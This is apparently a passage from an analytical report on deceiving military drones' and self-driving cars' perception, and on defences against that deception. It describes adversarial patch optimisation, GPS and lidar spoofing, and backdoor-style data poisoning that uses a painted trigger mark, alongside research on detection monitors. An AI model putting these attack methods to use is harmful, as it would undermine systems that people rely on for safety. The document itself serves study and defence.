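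Updating all those cars is consistent with a fault in their shared software, but investigators have not established that every pass had the same cause. Incidents also continued after the recall. The NTSB is investigating one on 12 January and another on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

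The school district reported these incidents, and its buses have cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally. Those cameras can show that a robotaxi passed a bus without stopping, even if the car's software never sent an agent a request for help. Militaries don't have a comparable camera beside every missile launcher to show when an unmanned system's software has missed it.

Waymo says that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that holds up, a fleet that nobody watches can be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeat one particular mistake many times.

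### Was human checking ever reliable?

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles. Their drivers presumably had the bus in front of them in good light, and they either missed the signals or ignored them. People with a full view can still make the wrong decision, so it would be unfair to compare automated perception with a perfect human observer.

Armies have long fooled human observers too. In 1944 a US unit of about 1,100 men impersonated much larger formations with inflatable tanks, recorded sounds and false radio traffic. Soldiers and students in the CCTV experiment missed a woman leaving a parcel even though she was on the only screen they had to watch.

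People can also reject a machine's correct answer, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. A crew that accepted the system's output without question would have done better.

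A human check is still useful despite these failures, because people and software tend to make different errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of targets and a person watching the same feed misses 66%. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 6.6%. Replacing the person with a second copy of the detector that makes exactly the same errors would leave the miss rate at 10%, even though the copy alone finds far more targets than the person does.

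In practice the gain would be smaller, since darkness or a good disguise can hide a target from both the person and the detector. If the person overlooked 90% of the targets that the detector missed, together they would still miss 9% of all targets. There is no gain unless the person sees some of the footage in which the detector found nothing.

People can also notice things that aren't on a detector's list of labels. In the CCTV experiment, 45% of those shown the woman with the parcel reported her. Similarly, Ukraine's reconnaissance crews notice fresh tracks across fields. A track isn't a target, and only someone who knows it wasn't there yesterday would see that it matters.

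Such knowledge could also have mattered for the vehicle that Maven found during the Baghdadi raid. A picture of it near the compound could show that it was a real vehicle, but not why it was there. Barakat says it was taking farm workers home. An analyst who had followed it on video since it set out would have had some evidence of whether that was true before the commander called in the attack.

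## How decoys and attacks mislead machine perception

Nobody was trying to deceive the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, or the Waymo car that passed the school bus. An enemy will try, and can interfere with machine perception at four points:

| What the attacker changes | Methods | What a person watching the feed would see |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Decoys, disguise, camouflage | The same false or altered object that the software sees |
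| The detector's reading of the scene | Adversarial patches | The real object with an odd pattern on it |
| The sensor signal | Spoofed satellite navigation, radar or lidar | Often genuine video, with objects in the wrong place on the map |
| The detector itself | Data poisoning | Genuine video, with a wrong label or none |

### Decoys, disguise and camouflage

A decoy gives a sensor the same evidence the real object would. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which summarises a Daily Telegraph investigation, describes Chinese manufacturers of inflatable Russian aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. Some of the aircraft reportedly cost only several hundred dollars. The makers advertise models that also imitate heat and radar signatures. It is unclear how many Russia has bought. The Telegraph found imports worth at least $121.8 million, but the customs category also covers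 camping and sports equipment. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, many Ukrainian inflatables contain heat sources that make them look much like real vehicles in infrared.

A more accurate image model may not help against a good decoy. Suppose *R* real launchers and *K* decoys look the same to the camera. Even a detector that finds all of them and never mistakes a lorry for a launcher gives:

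*share of alerts that are real = R ÷ (R + K)*

If a force deploys 10 launchers and 30 decoys, 25% of the apparent launchers are real. A commander who cannot tell them apart and fires ten accurate missiles at ten of them would destroy 2.5 real launchers on average. A sharper camera might reveal a seam or a missing wheel track. But if the picture contains no such clue, neither a better detector nor a person looking at the same picture can tell a decoy from a launcher.

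Decoys also use up the operator's time. In the earlier example, the software raised about 66 alerts an hour. If the drones also filmed 30 decoys an hour and the detector reported 95% of them, the operator would get about 94 alerts and have 38 seconds for each instead of 55. Even a decoy that fails close inspection takes up this time. In an article on air-defence decoys, the Modern War Institute argues that armies shouldn't dismiss cheap, imperfect ones, because limits on processing power and staff already make targeting difficult, even for a force with advanced surveillance.

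Disguise does the opposite and makes a dangerous object look harmless, as the dummies on the Houthi attack boats did. When it succeeds, the system misses a real threat instead of raising the false alarm that a successful decoy causes.

In 2026 Russia began painting military trucks with zebra stripes, which, unlike traditional camouflage, make them easier for people to see. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), the laboratory's Todd Humphreys explains that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a detector's training data, so the software may not recognise one. Engineers call an object unlike the training data "out of distribution". The painter only needs to guess which images the detector was trained on.

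Stripes that hide a truck from detection software protect it only if no operator is watching the feed. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, describes a "choose-and-forget" attack by Ukraine's AI-assisted drones, in which an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone then flies into it. An operator watching the right feed can still select a striped truck that the software missed.

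Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). A radar simulation at RAND supports this expectation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues added the echo of a foot-wide metal reflector to vehicles in radar images. A detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining on images with reflectors.

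Someone has to notice an attack before anyone can retrain the detector. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a force could develop a countermeasure in days to weeks and install a software update in hours. They give no fixed time for discovering the attack. Discovery depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings.

### Were people fooled, or software?

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 125 miles from the front. Open-source analysts and the Russian drone unit Rubicon confirmed that the target was a decoy, according to the military news site SOFX. UNITED24 Media reports that the drone has a Starlink satellite link that lets an operator control it live. If so, the decoy probably fooled a person. Software may have suggested the target first, but neither outlet reports this.

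Drones can also serve as decoys. By November 2024, more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine were unarmed decoys, according to two sources in ABC News' *Operation False Target*, and they looked the same as armed drones on a radar screen. Ukraine uses decoy drones too, according to two Ukrainian military sources in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025). Russian air defences fire at the decoys, and armed drones fly past while the crews reload. Software would have the same poor radar evidence as people, so this trick would probably work on an automated air defence as well.

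A newer tactic may be aimed at software. In November 2026, Russian troops were placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. Russian military bloggers say Ukraine attacks those roads with Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets on their own. UNN says the mannequins are probably meant to fool these drones, but that there is no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

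In an older case, Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a way of confusing computer vision models, RFE/RL reports. Moore's remark is the closest these cases come to official confirmation that a simple trick worked on software, but it included no test results.

| Case | Evidence that it fooled people | Evidence that it fooled software |
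|---|---|---|
| Model F-16 at Kanatove | Strong, if an operator was watching the drone's video | None reported |
| Decoy attack drones | Air-defence crews fire at them | They look the same as armed drones on radar |
| Tyres on aircraft wings | None reported | A US official's remark, without figures |
| Striped trucks | None reported | Expert opinion, without a field test |
| Mannequins on pickup trucks | None reported | No reliable data |

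The evidence on software may be thin partly because drones with machine vision are still fairly new. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked to develop them since at least mid-2023. Outsiders also can't easily tell why a drone ignored a truck, because the detector may have missed it or the operator may have preferred another target.

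The US Army plans to use unmanned vehicles as decoys. *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* (The Vanguard USA) reports that Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, described the idea on 12 October 2026. When the regiment has to break through a minefield, ground robots carrying radio transmitters would imitate a force preparing to cross in one place while the real force crossed elsewhere. Cheap drones would fly towards the enemy to provoke it into switching on its radars and jammers, which would reveal their positions. Price was describing concepts, not a funded programme, but *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) calls deception an emerging primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles.

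In an Army exercise without robots, described in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division put out inflatable guns and transmitters that sent false signals. Its opponents attacked the decoys and gave away their own positions. Because the radio signals matched the inflatables, an opponent who compared the two would have become more confident that the guns were real.

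### How an adversarial patch works

An adversarial patch doesn't have to look like anything. It exploits the way a particular detector turns pixels into a score. An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate how a small change to each part of a printed pattern would raise or lower the score for "vehicle". Software then adjusts the whole pattern slightly to lower the score, and repeats this many times on pictures with different angles, sizes and lighting. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, looked for the pattern that minimised this sum:

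*highest vehicle score + penalty for unprintable colours + penalty for abrupt colour changes*

The penalties keep the pattern to colours that a printer can reproduce and to shapes coarse enough for a distant camera to see.

People watching the video could notice an adversarial patch more easily than a good decoy. People who check only alerts are unlikely to catch either, because a patch that works prevents the alert and a decoy triggers one that shows what looks like a launcher.

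Developers who know about a patch can retrain the detector to ignore it, since the car is still visible in the picture. But retraining can't separate a decoy from a launcher if nothing in the picture distinguishes them.

The attacker's hardest task is making one printed pattern work on many vehicles and from many viewpoints. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested simulated two-metre patches against a segmentation model, which marks every pixel that belongs to a vehicle. A patch computed for a single picture, with no limit on its colours, erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A patch that had to work on every picture erased only 6.5%, and one restricted to printable colours erased 3%. A picture in which a patch makes a whole vehicle disappear may therefore show a pattern that works only in that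 picture.

### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the exact model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to it and must train a substitute, compute the attack on that, and hope it transfers to the real model. Attacks often transfer to some extent because models trained for the same job tend to learn some of the same features.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of each piece of knowledge on a small model that sorts pictures into ten classes:

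| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The exact model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret did little to protect it. An attacker who knew nothing about the model still cut its accuracy to 18%, where random guessing would score 10%. When the attacker trained a substitute model on blurred pictures, to imitate a different camera, the target model's accuracy rose only to 20%. But these attacks altered every pixel of a digital image, which an attacker cannot do to a real truck in a field. The experiment shows how much knowing the model helps an attacker before printing, distance and weather make the attack harder.

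Patches restricted to printable colours lost more in the transfer. Shrestha and colleagues made one for each of two segmentation models with different internal designs, called ConvNeXt and Swin, and tried both patches on both models. They subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size:

| Model under attack | Patch made for this model | Patch made for the other model |
|---|---|---|
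| ConvNeXt | 15.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Swin | 5.6 points | 3.2 points |

An attacker with the wrong model lost between two-fifths and three-fifths of the attack's effect, even though the two models share a decoder, the part that turns image features into labels. Each result comes from a single run in simulation.

The Swin result also shows that a detector may survive a test only because the attack was faulty. Swin looked immune at first because the calculation meant to improve the patch had failed, and the attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time, no better than an ordinary decal. After Shrestha and colleagues corrected the calculation, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

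### Distance, angle and weather

A patch can mislead a detector only if its pattern appears in the image's pixels, and the patch covers fewer pixels from farther away. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch is about 36 pixels across. At twice the height with the same lens, it is about 18 pixels across, and the camera averages much of the pattern into plain colour. The launcher in the earlier example was 12 pixels long. If the real launcher is 12 metres long, a two-metre patch on its roof would be two pixels wide.

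Shrestha and colleagues found a steep drop in simulation, even for an attacker with full access to the segmentation model. These figures are for a camera looking almost straight down:

| Height of the camera | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 3.6% |

Across all heights, success also fell as the camera tilted away from vertical, from 28.9% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees. Lighting made less difference, with 17.4% success in the morning and 10.8% in the evening. The simulation used only three test vehicles, so the direction of these trends is more reliable than the exact numbers.

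The patches had very little effect on detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of marking pixels. Compared with an ordinary decal of the same size, the patches raised the rate of missed vehicles by no more than 2.6 percentage points for any of the four detectors. Without that comparison, researchers might credit the pattern with an effect that any large sticker would have.

The researchers then printed a patch, put it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to real flying heights. None of the 21 usable attacks succeeded, but 21 attempts are too few to rule out a modest success rate. If the true rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance that all 21 failed (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the result is consistent with both the simulation and a patch that never works.

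Zhang and colleagues had a drone photographer film a real Jeep Wrangler in high desert from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches. They attacked three detectors with full knowledge of each. On digital images, the patches reduced detection to almost nothing. In the desert, the patches could confuse a detector from about 100 feet, for instance by making it report the Jeep as two objects, but they stopped working above that height. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which would be useless for a moving vehicle.

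They also calculate that a patch that works in 99% of frames would still let the detector recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video with about 30 frames a second. They think clever software could build a track from those detections. A simpler tracker might miss the vehicle. The earlier rule, which required a detection in three of five consecutive frames, would accept it less than once an hour if the patch worked or failed independently in each frame. In practice the patch's failures would probably come in runs, for example while the drone passed through an angle at which it didn't work, and a run would produce enough detections to satisfy the rule.

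Woo and Lee report stronger effects at greater heights. They trained a version of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on overhead pictures of cars and then attacked it. They used two kinds of patch, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof and three long strips on the ground around the car. In the field data, a camera on a building filmed one street from about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 metres. Three cars appear in more than 7,000 frames.

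With the roof sheet, the detector's average score in the street fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. If the normal score was 0.9 and the threshold was 0.5, even a fall to 34% would have hidden the car. In the car park the score fell to between 21% and 75%, and at 75% the same car would have stayed visible. In the street, the strips were less effective than the sheet, lowering the score to 43% and 75% of normal, although they had lowered it more in digital tests. The strips' effect depends on their exact position around a car, whereas the sheet moves with it.

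These field results warrant some caution. The caption of the results table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. YOLOv3 is also an old detector, and the attackers had full access to it. The cameras may partly explain the difference from the Jeep experiment, because a zoom lens at 60 metres can put more pixels on a patch than a wide lens at 30 metres.

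In digital tests with simulated rain, snow, fog and other effects, the roof sheet lowered the detector's score by 64%, compared with 73% in normal pictures. The effects weakened the detector more than they weakened the patch. Without any patch, average precision fell from 56% to 34%, so an attacker may not need one in bad weather.

### False signals

Satellite-navigation spoofing leaves the picture alone and changes where the software thinks the picture was taken. Most small drones rely on GPS as their only source for following a route, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, according to Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*. A drone that accepts a counterfeit signal will report the wrong position for itself and for everything it detects:

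*object's position = drone's position + distance and direction measured by the camera*

If the counterfeit signal shifts the drone's calculated position 200 metres east, every launcher and lorry it detects appears 200 metres too far east on the map. If another drone reports the same launcher in the correct place, the software that combines their tracks may show two launchers. The detector has identified the objects correctly, and only someone who recognised a road or building in the video would know that the map was wrong.

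A false altitude reading can do similar damage. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes attacks that try to make drones destroy themselves by making them register an altitude much higher than their true one. The same error can make a drone report objects in the wrong place. A camera tilted 45 degrees from vertical points at ground as far ahead as the drone is high, so a drone at 100 metres with an altitude reading of 300 will place an object 300 metres ahead instead of 100.

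An attacker can mislead lidar with false laser pulses. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, or 15 metres out and 15 back, so a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real reflection makes a surface appear 15 metres too close. Enough false points could look like an obstacle. The attacker must match the lidar's timing and keep a laser on the sensor, which is much harder when the sensor is on a moving drone than on a parked car.

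Radar is open to the same kind of interference. Zhang and colleagues describe transmitters that could add noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image if the attacker can track the radar very accurately. These could deceive both people and software because the false information is already in the image when it reaches them. An attacker who can do this has little reason to use a pattern that fools only the detector.

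### Corrupted training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds false examples to the detector's training data before the vehicle leaves the ground, such as pictures of launchers labelled "lorry". Many such pictures would make the detector worse in general, and its developers would probably notice. A more careful attacker mislabels only launchers with a particular mark, such as a yellow square on the roof. The detector then learns that the mark means "lorry" but still recognises launchers without it.

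Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal that a detector has been poisoned to miss launchers carrying a particular mark. If the detector finds 950 of 1,000 unmarked launchers in a test set, its detection rate is 95%, even if it would miss every marked launcher. A poisoner creates a weakness in the detector instead of having to find an existing one, as a patch attacker must, and can choose a mark that is easy to paint and visible from far away.

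DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a research programme on attacks against military AI, says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risk of data poisoning, but it cites no case from a war. An attacker would need access to the training data or to the people who label it. The training collections that Ukraine shares with its allies are too large for anyone to check every frame by eye.

An enemy might also corrupt the training data without hacking into any system. Drones film decoys as well as real equipment, and if the people who label the footage mistake a dummy launcher for a real one, the next detector will learn to report dummies as real launchers. Retraining on striped trucks carries a related risk, because Russia decides what those trucks look like.

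### How serious the threat is

Humphreys considers machine vision brittle because it often relies on very specific features to recognise an object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. These views can be reconciled because Humphreys is discussing stripes, which need only paint, whereas Zhang and colleagues are mainly discussing patterns that an attacker has to compute. Zhang and colleagues also say that cheaper methods that don't require such computation are often more practical and more effective.

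In one of their own experiments, they tried to stop software from identifying speakers in Mandarin recordings, as a force might do to protect its radio traffic. The software normally identified 82% correctly. That fell to 70% under a sophisticated computed attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% with a slightly lower sampling rate, which listeners didn't notice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which was designed to fool transcription software. But it shows that an attacker may not need any advanced technique to exploit a brittle detector.

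Their reassurance also has an important limit for unmanned systems, because they studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for future work. They do warn that many false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them, until the force had to ignore the AI.

A patch's effect also depends on range. A printed patch is unlikely to mislead a surveillance aircraft many kilometres away. A small attack drone may fly within 30 metres of its target, where the simulated patches worked best on the segmentation model and the patches on the Jeep still had some effect. But the drone may have locked on from further away, and none of these experiments tested whether a patch can break a lock.

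DARPA is less reassuring than Zhang and colleagues. In an undated statement, it says that attacks on AI have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The statement concerns techniques such as patches and poisoning, not decoys, since armies have used decoys for generations.

The striped trucks and mannequins of 2026 suggest that at least one army is now trying to deceive machine vision in combat. They don't contradict DARPA's statement, because neither involves a computed pattern and nobody has shown that either works. Defence Leaders, a trade publication, calls the effect of the stripes on targeting algorithms an open question. Ukraine has the footage to answer it. Analysts could find striped and plain trucks in recordings from the same roads and count how many of each the detector missed, but they would have to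 search the video themselves rather than rely on the detector.

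## How perception systems can catch deception themselves

A search of old recordings could show Ukraine which striped trucks its detectors had missed, but only after the trucks had driven on. Software can sometimes catch a deception while it happens by comparing two pieces of evidence that an attacker would have to falsify separately. If a radar tracks a boat where the camera's detector reports nothing, one of the two is probably wrong, and the system can alert the operator. A cross-sensor check tests whether two kinds of sensor evidence about an object agree, and this presence check is the simplest kind.

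Cross-sensor checks help most when one piece of evidence is hard to fake. Paint and a few dummies change how a boat looks, but a fast attack still requires a fast boat, and radar can measure its speed. A determined attacker may still fake both kinds of evidence, as the 10th Mountain Division did when it paired inflatable guns with matching radio signals. Even then, the check makes deception harder because the attacker needs transmitters as well as inflatables.

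### The disguised boat

Reifschneider's study of disguised boats tests this idea on port defence. A shore camera classifies each approaching boat, for example as fishing, sailing or recreational, and radar measures its track. The attacker can change the boat's appearance and choose its course, but cannot falsify the radar measurements.

The study first examines adversarial patches, which Reifschneider digitally added to the hulls of unmanned attack boats in shore-camera pictures. Without patches, three detectors found 91% to 96% of the boats. Patches computed with full knowledge of the detector hid 18% to 23% of the boats it had previously found. Patches computed for a different-sized model from the same family hid 18% to 29%, and patches tried on a detector of a different design hid only 5% to 8%. Each figure is based on 33 to 37 pictures, so small differences between the figures mean little.

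None of the 420 patch configurations made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. When a patch hides a boat from the camera, the boat still has a radar track, so a presence check would catch it. Physical disguise gets past both sensors, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector to use it. If the hull looks like a pleasure boat, the camera reports a pleasure boat, the radar shows a track in the same place, and the presence check finds nothing wrong.

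To catch disguised boats, Reifschneider compares a boat's class with its movement. A speed check flags a boat that travels faster than a cutoff for its class. A closing-rate check does the same for how quickly the boat is getting closer to the protected ship or berth. For recreational boats, the cutoffs are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. The closing-rate cutoff is lower because recreational boats often go fast past a berth but seldom head straight for it at that speed. Each cutoff is set to flag about 5% of the innocent approaches in a calibration sample.

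No public recordings of attack boats' tracks exist, so Reifschneider built them. Each test begins with the recorded track of an innocent vessel and switches, at a chosen distance, to a simulated run at the target. The table gives the share of attacks flagged when a boat labelled recreational turned to attack from within four nautical miles:

| Speed of a direct attack | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
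|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 30 knots | 96% | 99% |

At 15 and 20 knots, the attacker stays under the speed cutoff but is well above the closing-rate cutoff. At 10 knots, the attacker is below both, and Reifschneider counts the remaining flags as false alarms from the innocent part of the track.

An attacker who knows about the closing-rate check can approach at an angle:

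*closing rate = speed × cosine of the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the target*

At 20 knots and 60 degrees, the boat closes at only about 10 knots, and the closing-rate check flagged 27% of such attacks. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, it also closes at about 10 knots, but the speed check caught 104 of 105 attacks. To stay under both cutoffs, the attacker must approach slowly. Reifschneider's runs end 0.3 nautical miles from the target, so a boat starting six miles out must close 5.7 miles at no more than 10.9 knots. That takes at least 31 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for a direct run at 30 knots.

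An attacker can regain some surprise by turning late. When a boat spiralled in at 20 knots and turned straight towards the target at one mile, the closing-rate check flagged nearly every attack, but gave about a minute of warning or less. Boats that followed an innocent track until they were within a mile and then attacked directly also gave almost no warning. The checks therefore suit a port that can stop a boat quickly, or one with patrol craft that would investigate a vessel loitering for half an hour.

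False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. On new data, at least one of the two checks flagged 4.9% of all innocent approaches, but 12.3% of those by recreational boats, the class an attacker would most plausibly imitate. A harbour with 200 recreational approaches a day would get about 25 false alarms daily. With one attack a year, roughly one flag in 9,000 would be real.

In *When appearance and motion disagree*, most of the benefit came from knowing what the boat was heading for, rather than from comparing it with its class. When Reifschneider used the same cutoffs for every class, the closing-rate check still flagged 90% of the 20-knot attacks, down from 95% with class-specific cutoffs. Class mattered more for sailing boats, where detection fell from nine of nine tests to none, but those tests came from only five recorded trips.

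All of these results come from simulations that used one week of transponder reports along the US coast, from June 2023, in place of radar tracks. Real radar loses boats, produces false tracks and can confuse two vessels that pass close together, but the simulation matches every track to the right camera detection. The sample leaves out the many small boats that carry no transponder. The simulated attackers also changed speed instantly. Reifschneider presents the work as a way to compare defences and choose which to test further, and does not estimate how often they would stop a real attack.

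The method also depends on movement, so it doesn't help with a parked missile launcher. To tell a real launcher from a dummy, a force would have to watch long enough to see the vehicle drive, refuel or transmit, or find some other evidence that an inflatable doesn't reproduce.

### Consistency checks from a camera alone

A small drone or robotaxi may have to make such checks with much less equipment than a port has. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a system for self-driving cars that checks whether an object's label matches the way its box moves through the video. A patch may make a detector label a truck "person", but the box around the truck stays wide and moves at the speed of traffic. PercepGuard passes the sequence of boxes, without the pictures, to a second neural network, which classifies the object by the boxes' shape and movement.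 If that class differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

PercepGuard detected 99% of patch attacks and wrongly flagged up to 5% of ordinary objects. Against attackers who knew about it and also distorted the boxes, detection fell to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which brought detection back to 99% in simulation. In road trials, they displayed false images on a monitor or projected them onto the vehicle ahead, and PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two, in which both vehicles were moving at two miles an hour, because a pedestrian could also move at that speed.

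The researchers also estimated that evading the version without speed data would require an outdoor monitor about 120 inches across, at perhaps $40,000, or, for daylight, a projector that sells second-hand for $375,000. A well-funded force could afford either, but both cost far more than a printed patch.

Checks of this kind are weaker against attacks that don't change an object's label. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a printed pattern to make target-tracking drones misjudge their distance from a person and fly closer. They designed the pattern to keep the bounding boxes consistent over time, and report that it can bypass the latest consistency checks. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), small shifts to the boxes caused a car to mispredict where another vehicle was going. PercepGuard flagged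 only 4 of 400 scenes.

That test is not quite fair to PercepGuard, which was built to catch wrong labels. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports that it had an F1 score of 0.78 on 147 sequences in which attacks made the detector mistake cars for pedestrians. A score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. But an attacker can choose a kind of deception that PercepGuard was not built to catch.

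Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, check more of the scene. Their system, also called PhyScout, picks out distinctive points in each camera frame, such as the corners of buildings and kerbs. It uses the vehicle's recent movement to predict where those points will appear in the next frame, then measures how far off the prediction is. The result can expose several kinds of false signal:

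- If the satellite position suddenly jumps but the view changes smoothly, the position is probably false.
- If the position drifts gradually, the predicted points move away from the observed ones.
- If the detector stops reporting a vehicle but the points on it are still where they should be, the vehicle is probably still there.

PhyScout could therefore catch the false GPS signal that moved every launcher 200 metres on the operator's map, provided the camera had a clear view of the ground. It can also catch a detector's loss of an object, but only if the detector found the object first. If stripes have hidden a truck from the detector since it came into view, PhyScout has no earlier box to follow.

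In Xu and colleagues' tests, the check took 55 to 75 milliseconds, while the driving software took 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a wrong action. The check used about 8% of the processor's capacity. To disrupt it, an attacker had to move more than 62% of the matched points in a frame, which would take many patches at once.

These figures are weaker evidence for PhyScout than they appear. In most tests, the researchers changed values inside the driving software instead of deceiving a real sensor. They also chose the alarm thresholds after seeing how the system behaved in normal and attacked scenes. In their physical trial, a small ground robot drove indoors at one metre a second towards printed stop signs. PhyScout caught every altered sign without a false alarm, but this task is much easier than monitoring a drone's sensors as it flies over fields that all look alike.

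| | PercepGuard | PhyScout | Boat checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | An object's label and the movement of its box | Predicted and observed points in the video | A boat's class and its track |
| False alarms | Up to 5% | None in a small indoor trial | 4.9% overall, 12.3% for recreational boats |
| Result against an attacker who adapts | 85.6% to 99% detected in the designers' tests | No successful attack in the designers' tests | A slow or late approach can succeed |
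| Deception it cannot catch | Hidden objects, and most small shifts to the boxes | A physical decoy | A disguised boat that moves normally |

PercepGuard and PhyScout both take their main evidence from the camera, so a false picture can affect the check as well as the detector. The boat checks avoid this by taking movement from radar. But none of the three would expose a well-made dummy launcher, because it would be labelled a launcher, stays still as a parked launcher should, and is where the camera shows it.

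*VOGUES* tests whether the parts of an object behave consistently over time. It detected 96.8% of attacks with 3.3% false alarms, and attackers trying to evade it needed alterations 30 times as strong as in earlier work. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a simpler monitor that flags objects that repeatedly appear and disappear in successive frames. It might expose a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, because the detector would still find the vehicle every few seconds. But a lorry passing behind trees also flickers, so the monitor would need to tolerate ordinary interruptions.

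### When one false sensor dominates

A vehicle with several sensors doesn't automatically gain protection from them. Sensor fusion often works as a weighted average, in which a sensor with smaller expected errors gets a larger weight:

*combined position = (w₁ × position₁ + w₂ × position₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)*

*weight w = 1 ÷ (expected error)²*

Suppose a drone's satellite receiver normally has an error of one metre and its camera can estimate position to within ten metres. The satellite position gets a weight of 1 and the camera's gets 0.01. If a counterfeit signal moves the satellite position by 200 metres, the combined position is wrong by 198 metres. The camera's estimate was right, but it had almost no influence because the weights reflect how accurate each sensor is without interference.

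A common defence is to reject any reading too far from the expected value. This stops a sudden 200-metre jump, but an attacker can stay below the limit by shifting the signal half a metre at a time. Reifschneider concludes from earlier work on sensor fusion that a sensor that is still accurate helps only if the system explicitly checks whether the other sensors' readings conflict with it. Keeping the readings separate until after that check takes some storage and computing, and the system also needs a way to determine which sensor is correct.

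When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is false. The drone could stop using both, but that can be dangerous. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) deceived two of a drone's five sensors during take-off. An existing recovery method shut out all five and relied on the drone's past behaviour, and the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. When they repeated the attack during landing, it came down 15 metres from its destination.

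The DeLorean system works out which sensors are causing errors and shuts out only those. It estimates their missing values from recent flight data and keeps using the other sensors. In tests on four real vehicles and two simulated ones, it recovered from 93% of attacks. It correctly identified 96% of the sensors under attack and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. However, DeLorean needs another program to detect the attack first, and it assumes that the vehicle began its journey without interference. It also protects only the vehicle's estimates of its position and movement, not its ability to recognise objects such as a launcher.

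Lidar has similar checks. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected object's position with where its earlier movement suggests it should be, and reports a 98% success rate in detecting counterfeit cars. It leaves to future work attackers who can keep up the deception over many frames, who are the most likely to produce believable movement. *ADoPT* (2023) points out that software that turns lidar points into boxes before checking them may lose small objects such as pedestrians, so it checks the raw points instead. This check could not run on the ground if the vehicle sent only detections.

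### Training a detector on attacks

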